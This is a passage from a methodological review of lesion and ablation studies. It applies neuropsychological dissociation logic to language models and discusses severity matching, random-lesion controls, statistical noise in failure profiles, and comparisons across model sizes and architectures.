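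| Severity | Artifacts recognised | Natural kinds recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 6% |

Mild damage harms performance on artifacts more, because natural kinds have redundant support. That support collapses once too few features remain, so severe damage harms performance on natural kinds more. As in the shared-resource example, performance on both categories is better after the milder lesion, so these lesions fail Shallice's test.

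However, the model that Devlin and colleagues used may not be reliable. Perry tested whether it could handle new examples, whether it could scale to a realistic number of items, whether its results held after small changes in architecture, and whether its learning method fitted what is known about how people organise meanings. Perry found it deficient on all four and concluded that its results might be peculiar to that model.

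Later work shows how easily such deficits can change. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested another model of semantic knowledge. They trained 20 networks on each of two sets of 48 objects. In both sets, animals resembled one another more than they resembled artifacts, and had more features. The researchers then damaged connections or units throughout the network, without targeting any particular region, and tested how well it named the objects:

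| Damage | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | No reliable difference | Artifacts worse |
| Adding noise to weights | Animals worse | Animals worse, by less |
| Removing units | Animals slightly worse | Artifacts slightly worse |
| Shrinking all weights | Animals worse, unless damage was severe | Artifacts worse |

The architecture was the same throughout, so these selective deficits depended on the training data and the kind of damage. With the second training set, removing connections and adding noise had opposite effects, which could be mistaken for evidence of two separate parts.

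Guest and colleagues also damaged a network that carries out the steps of making tea or coffee. With mild to moderate damage, it tended to leave out whole stages when making coffee and to insert wrong ones when making tea. Four of the five kinds of damage they tried produced this pattern. They trace the difference to training. The network had learned only these two long tasks, so damage could make it slip from one into the other. When it slipped from making coffee into making tea, it left out the cream, which it wrongly added when it slipped the other way. This explanation doesn't require one part that starts stages and another that suppresses them.

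### Between normal and random errors

If severity explains most differences between deficits, error profiles should follow a path from normal performance towards random output. In 1997, Gary Dell and colleagues proposed such a hypothesis for picture naming. Healthy speakers' rare errors are mostly words related to the target, while random output would consist largely of invented and unrelated words. On this view, aphasic errors lie between the two. Ruml and Caramazza (2000) list among the hypothesis's assumptions that damage is global and that aphasic naming is continuous with normal naming.

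The simplest version would treat a damaged system as a mixture. If failure mode $k$ has rate $n_k$ in normal speech and $q_k$ in random output, its rate after damage would be

$$r_k = (1-w)\,n_k + w\,q_k$$

where $w$ runs from 0 to 1 as damage increases. Any two lesions with the same accuracy would then have the same profile, and a selective deficit would reveal only how severe the damage was. Dell's model was a simulated network and not a literal mixture, but this version makes the prediction easy to test. One pair of lesions with equal accuracy and clearly different profiles would refute it.

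Ruml and Caramazza objected that the 1997 model fitted the data poorly. Even after they improved the fitting method, the model could not account for five of the 21 patients. They also argued that even an accurate fit would not support the broader conclusions, and that testing those conclusions requires using several related tasks and comparing different models.

In *Voxel-based lesion-parameter mapping*, Dell, Schwartz and colleagues use a later version of the model that replaces one overall level of damage with separate levels for the connections from meanings to words, from words to sounds, and from heard speech to sounds. Damage to the first set mainly causes wrong words, and damage to the second mainly causes invented ones. All three levels were needed to explain the variation among patients. They cite a test on 94 people with aphasia in which the model explained 94.5% of the variance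 in naming errors, though it could not reproduce a few patients' profiles.

With several kinds of damage, the profiles between normal and random form a region instead of a single path. Some language-model failures probably lie outside this region. For example, Gemma repeated "the" endlessly after losing one gate matrix, which is neither normal text nor what choosing tokens at random would produce.

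### Dissociations as evidence for the best explanation

Even a double dissociation that passes Shallice's test shows only that each lesion removed something the other left intact. In *How much can we learn from double dissociations?*, Chater considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. To extend the example, suppose task X needs parts 1 to 100 of a network and task Y needs parts 2 to 101. Removing part 1 abolishes X and spares Y, and removing part 101 does the opposite. The dissociation is perfect, although the tasks share 99 of the 100 parts each needs.

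Double dissociations also typically fail to reveal the modules in a modular system, according to *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, which bases this conclusion on systematic lesions of a simple electrical system.

These objections are reasons not to treat a dissociation as proof of specialisation, but it can still be evidence. In Plaut and Shallice's network, damage to the first connections of the direct pathway impaired abstract words more than concrete ones at all nine severities, averaged over 50 random lesions at each. A researcher who knew nothing about the network could correctly infer that abstract words depended more on those connections, but would be wrong to conclude that the connections served only abstract words. Malharin and colleagues likewise describe their results as a division of labour that emerged during training, with partial specialisation.

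How strongly a dissociation supports specialisation depends on how often unspecialised components would show the same dissociation. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a component is equally likely to be specialised or not. If a gap between two tasks at one severity would appear in 90% of specialised components and 60% of unspecialised ones, finding it raises the probability of specialisation only from 50% to 60%. If a pattern that passes Shallice's test and recurs across severities and masks would appear in 70% of specialised components and 10% of unspecialised ones, finding that pattern instead raises the probability from 50% to about 88%.

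These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for language models. Researchers could estimate the rate for unspecialised targets by lesioning many random sets of weights at several severities and counting how often the same pattern appears.

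## Matching severity when components are compared

Roll and colleagues' central claim is that attention lesions and feed-forward lesions make a language model fail in different ways. Their main comparison matches the two by severity, but lesions of equal severity can disturb a network by very different amounts. They therefore added controls that match other quantities, such as the number of weights removed, the visible damage to the text or the change inside the network.

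### The size of the contrast

For each model, layer and severity, Roll and colleagues averaged the profiles of the three feed-forward lesions and subtracted the average profile of the four attention lesions. The five models have 90 layers in total, so the four severities gave 360 differences. The average of these differences has a length of 3.73 percentage points, the figure given earlier (95% interval 2.45 to 5.66). At complete removal, the length is 8.05 points (4.45 to 14.46).

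The contrast is mostly small shifts in many symptoms. Unclear meaning, off-topic answers and false starts were more common after feed-forward lesions, by 2.7, 1.4 and 1.0 points respectively. After correction for testing 21 symptoms, only unclear meaning and false starts differed significantly. False starts count as a fluency symptom, although Roll and colleagues summarise attention lesions as doing more harm to fluency.

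Raising the severity by one step shifts the profile about as much as changing the type of component does (a median of 3.68 points). If feed-forward lesions are in effect one step more severe than attention lesions with the same $s$, severity alone could produce a contrast of this size. The similar sizes of the two shifts are not enough to determine whether severity explains the contrast, because the shifts could change different symptoms.

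The contrast also depends on severity. Roll and colleagues averaged six symptoms that feed-forward lesions raised overall, including unclear meaning, off-topic answers and repetition loops, and found them 1.25 points more common after feed-forward lesions. The remaining symptoms differed by 0.08 points. But at a severity of 25% the effect reversed in Gemma and Llama, so researchers who tested only mild lesions would have reached the opposite conclusion in two of the three model families.

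There are $\binom{7}{3} = 35$ ways to divide the seven matrices into groups of three and four. The division into feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest difference, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The next largest difference was 3.27 points, between the key, query and value matrices and the other four. Single lesions are much harder to tell apart. A classifier trained on some models' profiles identified the type of component in a new model with 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

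All five models shifted in broadly the same direction, but a test that treated each model as one observation gave $p = 0.091$. That appears to be the lowest value the test can produce with five models, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### Random lesions with the same number of weights

Zeroing randomly chosen weights, equal in number to those in the key or gate matrices, did not shorten Gemma's responses. The number of weights removed therefore cannot explain why the text collapsed without those matrices.

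However, a random lesion of equal size is spread much more thinly. If its weights come evenly from the same thirteen layers, a lesion the size of the key matrices removes about 1% of every matrix, and one the size of the gate matrices removes a little under a third. The control matches the number of weights removed, but not how concentrated the damage is or how far it moves the network's state.

The evidence from symptoms is weaker than the evidence from length. In one scoring, two of 20 responses (10%) went off topic after complete removal of the key matrices, compared with 1.7% after the random lesions. The share of responses with any symptom was 20% both after the key lesion and in the intact model.

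Roll and colleagues averaged three random draws. If a targeted lesion were no different from a random one, it would still do more harm than all three draws a quarter of the time. A single draw can be misleading. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating one random set of attention heads in Pythia 1B moved the measured score from 4.05% to 36.05%, but eight more random sets averaged 8.02%. In OLMo 1B, the random sets all gave nearly the same score. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing six random layers gives highly variable results because some draws include critical early layers.

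Drawing the random parts from the same layers as the targeted ones reduces this problem. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used half of a set of word-copying examples to find the five most important heads in GPT-2 Small. On the other half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 draws of either kind matched the effect of the selected five.

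Those heads clearly mattered more than most. To test whether they mattered for copying in particular, Huang subtracted the harm that the ablations did to arithmetic from the harm they did to copying, then compared the result with that for random heads. The difference was not significant ($p = 0.078$), and it shrank in a larger run ($p = 0.274$). A random control can show that a component matters more than an average part of the network without showing that its loss causes a particular kind of failure.

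### Matching the visible damage

Perhaps feed-forward lesions only produce shorter text or more symptoms of every kind. To test this, Roll and colleagues paired each feed-forward lesion with the attention lesion that did the most similar visible damage in the same model, layer and severity:

| Matched on | Length of the average difference |
|---|---|
| Severity only | 3.73 points |
| Response length | 3.25 points |
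| Symptom burden | 4.60 points |
| Length and burden | 4.22 points |

The contrast remains under all three kinds of matching, so a difference in response length or total burden is unlikely to explain it. But the matches were loose. Only four attention lesions were available to match with each feed-forward lesion, and the typical pair still differed by about 0.7 standard deviations in length or burden.

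Ablations that cause similar visible damage can also disturb the inside of the network in different ways. A model that loops until the token limit can produce as many words as one that answers properly.

### Matching the change inside the network

Roll and colleagues also matched lesions by their effect on the model's probabilities and internal state. They lesioned three feed-forward matrices at four severities in four layers each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, for a total of 96 lesions. They paired each one with the attention lesion in the same layer that caused the most similar disturbance, whatever its severity. A mild gate lesion could therefore be paired with complete removal of the keys.

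They measured disturbance in two ways on the same 20 prompts: as the KL divergence of the next-word probabilities, and as the relative change in the last layer's residual stream at the final token. The table gives the median mismatch within pairs and the median distance between their failure profiles:

| Matched on | Mismatch | All 96 pairs | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word KL | 5% | 28.3 points | 15.9 | 41.1 |
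| Residual state | 1% | 28.3 points | 17.0 | 46.2 |
| Both together | 7% and 5% | 27.2 points | 16.7 | 39.8 |

Roll and colleagues conclude that matching on these measures does not make feed-forward profiles resemble attention profiles.

The match may be less close than the mismatch figures suggest. For partial lesions, disturbance may have been measured with different masks from those that produced the scored text. The next-word measure also covers only the start of a response, and two lesions that disturb the first word equally can have different effects later. Roll and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that lesions have yet to be matched on generated text and on the internal states of every layer.

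### How much of the 27 points is chance

The 3.73 figure is the length of an average difference, so opposite errors cancel, whereas 27.2 is the median length of single differences. If a symptom is 20 points more common in one pair and 20 points less common in the next, the average difference is zero but the median distance is 20. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that matching made the contrast seven times larger.

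Each profile in those pairs rests on only 20 prompts. Suppose two lesions have the same underlying rate $p$ for some symptom. Greedy decoding makes each response repeatable, but the observed rates still depend on which prompts are in the test. With $n$ independent prompts for each lesion, the typical difference between the observed rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $n = 20$ this is 14.5 percentage points, on one symptom alone. A profile has many symptoms, and the squared differences add up:

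$$\text{typical chance distance} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{2p_k(1-p_k)}{n}}$$

Across all lesioned models, the rates were 43.4% for repetition loops, 39.4% for off-topic answers and 14.4% for unclear meaning. For these three symptoms, the distance expected by chance is 24.7 points, close to the observed median of 27.2.

The calculation probably overstates the effect of the prompts, because both lesions in a pair received the same ones. If some prompts cause loops under almost any lesion, the two sets of responses are correlated and part of the variation cancels. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance distance falls to 17.4 points. But the calculation also leaves out the other 18 symptoms and the draw of the mask, which both increase the chance distance.

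The square of the observed difference is roughly the sum of the squares of the chance difference and the real difference. A chance difference of 24.7 points would therefore leave a real difference of about 11, and one of 17.4 would leave about 21. Some real difference is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Chance may also help explain why the distances were so much smaller in Gemma than in Llama. The Gemma model was instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), while the Llama model in this test appears not to have been. Across the study, instruction-tuned models had 81% fewer symptoms, and symptom rates near zero vary less by chance.

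Even if the distance is real, it may not come from the difference between attention and feed-forward blocks. A query lesion and a value lesion with the same disturbance might differ just as much. The comparison needs a baseline that pairs each attention lesion with a lesion to a different attention matrix under the same matching rule. If those pairs were also about 27 points apart, the distance would not be evidence of anything particular to feed-forward matrices. Roll and colleagues could compute this baseline without new lesions because they already have the scored profiles and disturbance measurements.

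Averaging the 96 matched differences before taking the length would also help, because the result would be comparable with 3.73. If the pairs were independent, averaging would reduce a chance distance of 25 points to about 2.5. A true contrast of 3.7 points would then be only slightly larger than the noise, so a convincing test would need more pairs or more prompts.

### What different masks show

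The closest available substitute for the missing baseline is the earlier check in Gemma, which used different random masks. In that check, the profiles of a key lesion and a feed-forward lesion differed by 17.3 points, and those from two masks on the same matrix differed by 13.5 points.

Most of the distance between components would therefore appear even if the component stayed the same. Subtracting the squared distances leaves about 11 points for the component itself. This estimate is rough because it rests on 18 comparisons between components and 24 between masks, many of which share lesions.

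The mask check also matches severity but not disturbance, so the remaining 11 points could arise because a 75% feed-forward lesion disturbs Gemma more than a 75% key lesion. The matched pairs address disturbance but lack the mask check's baseline for chance. No published control in the study both matches disturbance and includes that baseline.

Some components also need more masks than others. In layer 10 of Gemma, the average response length had a standard deviation across five masks of 2.79 for the gate matrix and 0.74 for the key matrix. A researcher who chose the number of masks based on the key lesions would underestimate the uncertainty for the gate.

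The choice of outcome can hide this variation. In a larger analysis with 278 patients and 50 seeds, Yang and colleagues found that their count of matched patients varied by only 1.0–1.5% under noise. But a search over many lesions can find good matches with every seed even if individual lesions behave quite differently from seed to seed.

### Matching on a consequence of the lesion

A researcher chooses severity before the experiment, but disturbance, response length and symptom burden result from the lesion, so matching on any of them changes what the comparison measures. For example, gate lesions might cause loops because they strongly disturb the early layers. Comparing them with key lesions that disturb those layers equally could then make the difference in loops disappear, even though gate lesions cause more loops at the same severity.

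Roll and colleagues' adjustments show how much the answer can depend on such a choice. Using regression, they removed the part of each symptom rate that response length and word variety could predict. The profile distance fell to 2.52 points, and to 2.10 when they also removed the part predicted by repeated words. Repeated words are much of what the battery counts as a repetition loop, so this second adjustment removes part of the failure under study. The adjustment for length and variety also reversed the difference in loops, which went from 0.86 points more common after feed-forward lesions to 1.74 points less common.

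Researchers who map human brain lesions have the same problem with the size of a stroke. Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2026), in *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology*, used brain scans from 183 patients and simulated a deficit caused only by damage to one small region. Their analysis linked a median of 584 small volumes of brain tissue to the deficit without controlling for lesion size, and a median of 11 when they controlled for it. When they simulated scores unrelated to any brain region, controlling for lesion size increased the number of false links. They recommend justifying each control and reporting results with and without it.

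*Relative contributions of lesion location and lesion size* likewise found that removing from patients' scores everything that lesion size could predict eliminated some effects and greatly reduced the others. It warned that this correction may be too strict.

The comparison with strokes is limited because blood vessels determine both where a stroke occurs and how large it is, whereas a researcher can set the site and severity of an ablation separately. In a neural network, the two become linked only when the researcher selects lesions by their effects.

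The measure used for matching also matters. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches ablations by the size of the change they make to the residual stream, adding random features to the control until it removes about as much as the targeted lesion. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that a random change usually does less harm than a targeted one of the same size, because it mostly points in directions the network does not use. If so, a control matched on size would make the targeted change look more distinctive than it is. Ferrara instead adjusts the random change until it affects the output about as much as the targeted one does. This worked in only one of the two models tried, and overshot in the other.

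Matching on output has its own problem, because the output includes the answer under study. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, compared ways of making the same internal change to a model, such as replacing the signal for a singular subject with that for a plural one. They rescaled the changes to equal size or to equal KL divergence, then checked whether the changes had the same effect on the choice between "is" and "are". In one set of 304 cases, the average gap between their effects on the answer scores was 0.181 at equal size and 0.021 at equal KL.

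Part of that agreement could come from the matching method itself, since "is" and "are" contribute to the KL divergence. Excluding the two answers from the calculation raised the gap slightly, to 0.029. In a second task, choosing between "himself" and "herself", matching without the answers left a larger gap than not matching.

Matching can also discard the most informative cases. In one comparison in the "himself" and "herself" task, the researchers could match only 16 of 40 cases within the range they had set. When they later widened the range, the newly matched cases generally had larger gaps than the first 16. Reports of matched results should therefore include the number of failed matches.

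The text used to measure disturbance also matters. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared ways of steering a model, which means adding a vector to its internal state to change its behaviour. They held the KL divergence on neutral sentences equal across methods, but caution that equal divergence there need not mean equal disruption of the task. For lesions, it is safer to measure disturbance on the prompts the model will answer, and to repeat the comparison with a second measure.

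### Curves instead of a single match

Much of the objection applies to choosing one matching point. The alternative is to lesion each component at many severities and plot each failure rate against the disturbance. If $D_c(s)$ is the average disturbance from lesioning component $c$ at severity $s$, and $r_{c,k}(s)$ is the rate of failure $k$, the curve consists of the points

$$\big(D_c(s),\; r_{c,k}(s)\big), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

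If lesions to two components cause the same failures at every level of disturbance, the components have the same curve, even if it takes different severities to reach each level. If the curves separate, the plot shows where, and whether the result depends on the level chosen for matching. It also shows the levels at which the components can't be compared because only lesions to one of them disturb the network that much.

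Disturbance is still a consequence of the lesion when curves are used. The curves compare components at a given disturbance, so plots against severity are still needed to show what happens when a given fraction is removed. Ferrara takes a similar approach, setting a range of doses in advance and fitting a dose-response model to avoid selecting runs by their observed divergence. A researcher who distrusts every measure of disturbance can use a state-trace plot, which omits disturbance.

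### A procedure for comparing two components

The following steps would address most of the gaps in the existing controls:

1. Lesion both components at about eight severities, including mild ones such as 5% and 10%. Add more levels wherever the text changes quickly.
2. Use at least five masks at each partial severity, and more if the results vary widely. Build each series by removing further weights without restoring any.
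3. Measure disturbance with the same masks that produce the text. One way is to give both models the intact model's responses and average the KL divergence over every word. Measure the change in the residual stream as well.
4. Score about 200 prompts instead of 20. For the three common symptoms in the earlier calculation, this reduces the chance distance between two profiles from 24.7 to 7.8 points. More masks cannot replace more prompts, since each reduces a different source of variation.
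5. Plot the failure rates against disturbance. Compare the disturbance at which each failure reaches a chosen rate, such as 10%, and compare the whole profiles at several equal disturbances.
6. Add random lesions, removing more weights until they cause the same disturbance. Also compare different masks on one component, and two components of the same type.
7. Report the share of responses too degraded to score at every severity, along with the results at equal severity.

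One precedent for the number of random lesions is *SteerCheck* (2026), which compares a steering vector with 320 random vectors at the same KL divergence. The steering vector's effect was 4.23, and the largest effect among the ordinary random vectors was 2.78.

A further correction helps when comparing profiles. The distance between two measured profiles is positive even if the lesions are equivalent, because chance differences never have negative length. To avoid this, a researcher can split the prompts into two halves and multiply the differences found in each half:

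$$\hat d^{\,2} = \sum_k \big(a_k^{(1)} - b_k^{(1)}\big)\big(a_k^{(2)} - b_k^{(2)}\big)$$

Here $a_k^{(1)}$ is the rate of failure $k$ for component A in the first half of the prompts, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If the halves are independent, their errors cancel on average, so the expected result for equivalent lesions is zero. Splitting the masks the same way removes the bias caused by sampling them.

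Here are invented results for two components, averaged over masks. Rates are percentages of all responses:

| Severity | A: KL | A: loops | A: invented words | B: KL | B: loops | B: invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 40 | 12 | 0.6 | 24 | 17 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 38 | 35 |

At a severity of 0.5, the profiles are 16 points apart. Lesions to A cause far more loops than lesions to the other component, but both cause invented words equally often. A researcher who tested only this severity might conclude that A prevents repetition.

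At an equal KL divergence of 0.6, the profiles are 12 points apart because of invented words, which occur in 5% of responses for A and 17% for B. Loops are almost equally common, at 25% for A and 24% for B. A's extra loops at equal severity came from the larger disturbance that its lesions cause.

The onsets are consistent with this reading. By linear interpolation between the measured points, loops reach 20% at a KL divergence of about 0.47 for A and 0.49 for B. Invented words reach 10% at about 1.24 for A and 0.37 for B.

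Suppose profiles typically differ by 4 points, both between masks on one component and between two components of the same type. The 12-point difference at a divergence of 0.6 is then well above that baseline, but the 3-point difference at 0.2 is below it. If random lesions with a divergence of 0.6 cause loops in 22% of responses and invented words in 6%, then A's failures are much like those caused by random damage, and only B's invented words need a separate explanation.

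Completely removing A produces a KL divergence of 4, and no lesion to B is severe enough to match it. If 90% of the model's responses after this removal are strings of punctuation, the fall in loops from 40% to 5% does not show recovery, and the researcher should report that lesion separately.

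## Comparing models of different size and design

Two models can respond differently to a lesion of the same severity in the same component, even if the lesion disturbs both equally. One reason is that they start with different margins. In the earlier example, a component and its counterweight together gave the right word 7 points, the rest of the network favoured a wrong word by 4, and greedy decoding changed the word at a severity of 43%. That example is model B below. Models A and C differ from it only in $m$, the number of points that the rest of the network adds to the right word's lead:

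| Model | Rest of the network, $m$ | Intact lead | Severity at which the word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 1 | 14% |
| B | −4 | 3 | 43% |
| C | +1 | 8 | Never |

A severity of 25% ruins the answer in A but has no visible effect in B or C. A larger model might resemble C because it is more confident in its answers, or because it has more components and each contributes a smaller share of the lead.

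Deleting one layer also removes a larger share of a model with fewer layers. It removes 8% of the layers in GPT-2 Small, which has 12, and 2% in GPT-2 XL, which has 48. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with more layers were more robust, although deleting the first layer was catastrophic. GPT-2 models also withstood the damage better than Pythia models. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which may increase redundancy, and has fewer parameters per layer.

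### Checks at 3 and 7 billion parameters

Roll and colleagues got their main results from models with about a billion parameters. In a Qwen 2.5 model with seven billion, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms on the Text Aphasia Battery, but damaging several layers at once did. With this wider damage at 25% severity, the loop rate was 0.41 for gate lesions and 0.02 for key lesions. The rate for key lesions stayed near the intact model's level until severity reached 75%, so the difference may be partly because key lesions need a higher severity to have the same effect.

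A test of a Qwen 2.5 model with three billion parameters used 70 items on syntax and meaning. A 75% gate lesion in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 percentage points on syntax and 30 points on meaning, while key and up lesions left accuracy near the intact level. On average across the three layers tested (7, 18 and 28), gate lesions lowered accuracy by 17.5 points on syntax and 10 points on meaning. These averages are exactly a third of the losses in layer 7, so gate lesions in the other two layers had no net effect when taken together.

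A similar test of the seven-billion-parameter model found no loss of accuracy, but it used only 20 items and damaged only a middle layer. Since the smaller model had failed only after damage to an early layer, the two results don't show that the larger model withstands damage better. The test could also have missed a modest effect. If a lesion had a 10% chance of ruining each answer, there would still be a 12% chance that it ruined none of the 20.

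The symptom check at seven billion parameters covered 12 conditions, compared with about 2,500 lesions in the main study. The larger models also came from a different family than the billion-parameter ones. Roll and colleagues treat these checks as exploratory. The results are consistent with the idea that larger models can take more damage before their text fails, but they do not separate the effect of size from the effects of model family, layer and test.

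### Tolerance does not follow size

Damage to one layer can still matter in a much larger model. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) zeroed activations one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers. Zeroing a layer up to about layer 30 badly degraded the model's ability to keep different meanings apart, but zeroing a later one had much less effect. The experiment measured internal states and output probabilities, which can change without producing symptoms in the generated text.

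The search for aphasia-like text in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* allows another comparison, because it removed attention heads until each model reached the same outcome. The following lesions made a retelling of Cinderella resemble Wernicke's aphasia, according to the study's classifier:

| Model | Parameters | Heads removed | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 13 | 10% |
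| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 244 | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 276 | 27% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 109 | 7% |

Neither the number of heads removed nor their share of all heads rises steadily with model size. The search also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible lesion, so removing a different, smaller set of heads might have had the same effect.

Tolerance of very small lesions varies just as much. Removing a single head left the story word for word the same for 1,305 of the 1,600 heads in Llama 2 13B, but for only 64 of the 896 heads in Qwen3.5-9B. The Qwen model has an unusual design in which three quarters of the layers use linear attention, where each head keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of positions. This design may explain the difference, but the two models also differ in training. A changed word is also not necessarily a failure.

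Size gives little protection against carefully chosen damage. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* counted how many neurons one has to mask, in order of estimated importance, to raise a model's perplexity at least tenfold on a short text. It took four neurons in Llama models with one and three billion parameters, five in one with eight billion, and seven in one with 70 billion. The share of neurons masked was about ten times smaller in the largest Llama model than in the smallest. In models trained from Qwen on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the count was 23 at 1.5 billion parameters, three at seven billion and 28 at 32 billion.

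### Whether instruction tuning protects a model

Roll and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced symptom burden by 81%, while the profiles of tuned and untuned models remained similar, with an average correlation of 0.857. The comparison used two pairs of models, from the Llama and OLMo families.

The 81% figure does not show how much of the reduction was in symptoms caused by the lesions, because untuned models can fail without any lesion. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, several intact base models looped on the Cinderella task under plain greedy decoding, and the classifier rated some of their stories as up to 99% likely to be machine failures. The researchers therefore added a penalty on repeated words, which Roll and colleagues did not use in their main experiment.

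To measure how well a model is protected against a lesion, one has to subtract its average number of symptoms per response when intact from its average after the lesion. Suppose an untuned model averages 2.0 symptoms when intact and 2.1 after a lesion, while its tuned version averages 0.1 and 0.4. The tuned model has 81% fewer symptoms after the lesion, but the lesion added three times as many to it (0.3 versus 0.1).

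Even a real reduction could mean two things. If $r(s)$ is the rate of lesion-caused failures in the untuned model, the tuned model might follow either of these curves:

$$\text{protection: } k\,r(s),\; k<1 \qquad\qquad \text{moved threshold: } r(s-\delta)$$

Tuning may protect a model, making failures rarer at every severity, including complete removal. It may instead move the threshold, so that the tuned model fails in the same way as the untuned one once the lesion is larger by $\delta$. For example, a tuned model at 75% severity might resemble its untuned version at 50%. An average over all severities cannot distinguish these two cases.

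The correlation of 0.857 between the profiles also does not show whether the protection is uniform. It is compatible with uniform protection, because multiplying every symptom rate by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged. But two models would also correlate highly if they shared only the broad pattern seen in lesioned models, where loops and off-topic answers are common and most other symptoms in the battery are rare. Separate severity curves for the tuned and untuned models, with intact rates subtracted, would be more informative.

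### Floors and ceilings

A test can make one model look more robust than another because their scores have different amounts of room to fall. A ceiling effect occurs when a model starts so far above what the test requires that real damage barely lowers its score. A floor effect occurs when the score is already near its minimum and can fall little further.

Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ for accuracy $a$, measure the model's underlying ability, and a lesion lowers them by 1 in three models:

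| Intact accuracy | Accuracy after the lesion | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 8 |
| 60% | 36% | 24 |
| 5% | 2% | 3 |

The underlying damage is the same in all three, but the middle model seems to suffer most.

In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, neither of the two intact Llama 2 models exactly repeats any of the five repetition items in the Text Aphasia Battery, so lesions cannot lower their scores. For example, when prompted to repeat "breakfast", the intact Llama 2 13B outputs "Sure! Breakfast.", which fails the exact-match rule. The intact Qwen3.5 models repeat all five items, and lesions reduce that number by four on average.

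The same study's 15 short-answer items include these five. Lesions reduced the number of correct answers by a median of 8.5 in the newer Qwen3.5 models and four in the older models, but the difference nearly disappears when the losses are measured against each model's initial lead over guessing. The Qwen3.5 models began with 13 or 14 correct answers, and the older ones with six to ten. Guessing would give about 3.3, from five questions with six options and five with two. A Qwen3.5 model that falls from 13.5 to 4.5 keeps about 11% of its lead over guessing, and an older model that falls from eight to four keeps about 14%.

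### A dense model and a mixture-of-experts model

Wang and colleagues compared designs directly by lesioning OLMo and OLMoE, the models that they had scored with the Aphasia Quotient. OLMo is dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each feed-forward block. In OLMoE, the router scores a layer's 64 experts for every token and uses the best eight. If $E_e$ is the output of expert $e$ and $g_e$ is the weight that the router gives it, the block computes

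$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top 8}} g_e(x)\, E_e(x)$$

In each model, Wang and colleagues damaged up to 2% of the units most involved in learning from Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia transcripts. As severity rose in the dense model, the scores for the two types of damage converged at similar low values. In OLMoE the scores diverged, falling faster when the Wernicke-linked experts were damaged. Wang and colleagues conclude that language functions overlap in the dense model, while experts are more modular and allow more selective damage.

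Whether 2% is the same severity in both designs depends on what one counts. OLMoE has about seven billion parameters and uses about one billion per token. A token uses everything outside the experts but only an eighth of the experts' parameters, so the unused six billion are seven eighths of the experts' total, $X$:

$$\tfrac{7}{8}X \approx 6 \text{ billion}, \qquad X \approx 6.9 \text{ billion}$$

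OLMoE has 1,024 experts with about 6.7 million parameters each, so damaging 2% of them, or 20 experts, alters about 134 million parameters. Wang and colleagues do not give the dense model's size, but it has as many layers as OLMoE, which suggests about one billion parameters. If so, 2% of its feed-forward dimensions would hold at most 20 million parameters, and the lesion in OLMoE would affect at least six times as many.

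Parameters used per token give a different answer. Each token uses eight experts in each of 16 layers, or 128 in all. The damaged share of these depends on how often the router chooses the 20 damaged experts:

| How often each damaged expert is used | Damaged experts used per token | Share of 128 | Damaged parameters used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% of tokens (the average) | 2.5 | 2% | 17 million |
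| 50% of tokens | 10 | 8% | 67 million |
| Every token | 20 | 16% | 134 million |

If the router uses the damaged experts about as often as the average expert, the two lesions are about equal by this measure. But the selection method favours experts that the router uses often, so the dose in OLMoE is probably higher than in the dense model, where it is always 2% because every token uses every dimension.

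This suggests another explanation for the separated curves. If the router uses the Wernicke-linked experts on 50% of tokens and the Broca-linked ones on 25%, lesioning the Wernicke-linked set affects twice as many tokens. Its curve would fall faster even if neither set had a special language function. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that routing might partly explain why lesions in such models seem localised. They compared OLMoE with a dense model to address this, but that comparison does not control for how often OLMoE uses each set. A better control would match the two sets by how often the router uses them, and compare each with random experts used equally often.

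The replacement weights may also differ in size between models. Wang and colleagues drew them uniformly between $-a$ and $a$, with $a = \sqrt{6/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. A narrow expert therefore gets larger random weights than a wide dense block. With a stream of 2,048 entries, for example, the random weights in an expert 1,024 wide are 1.8 times as large as those in a dense block 8,192 wide.

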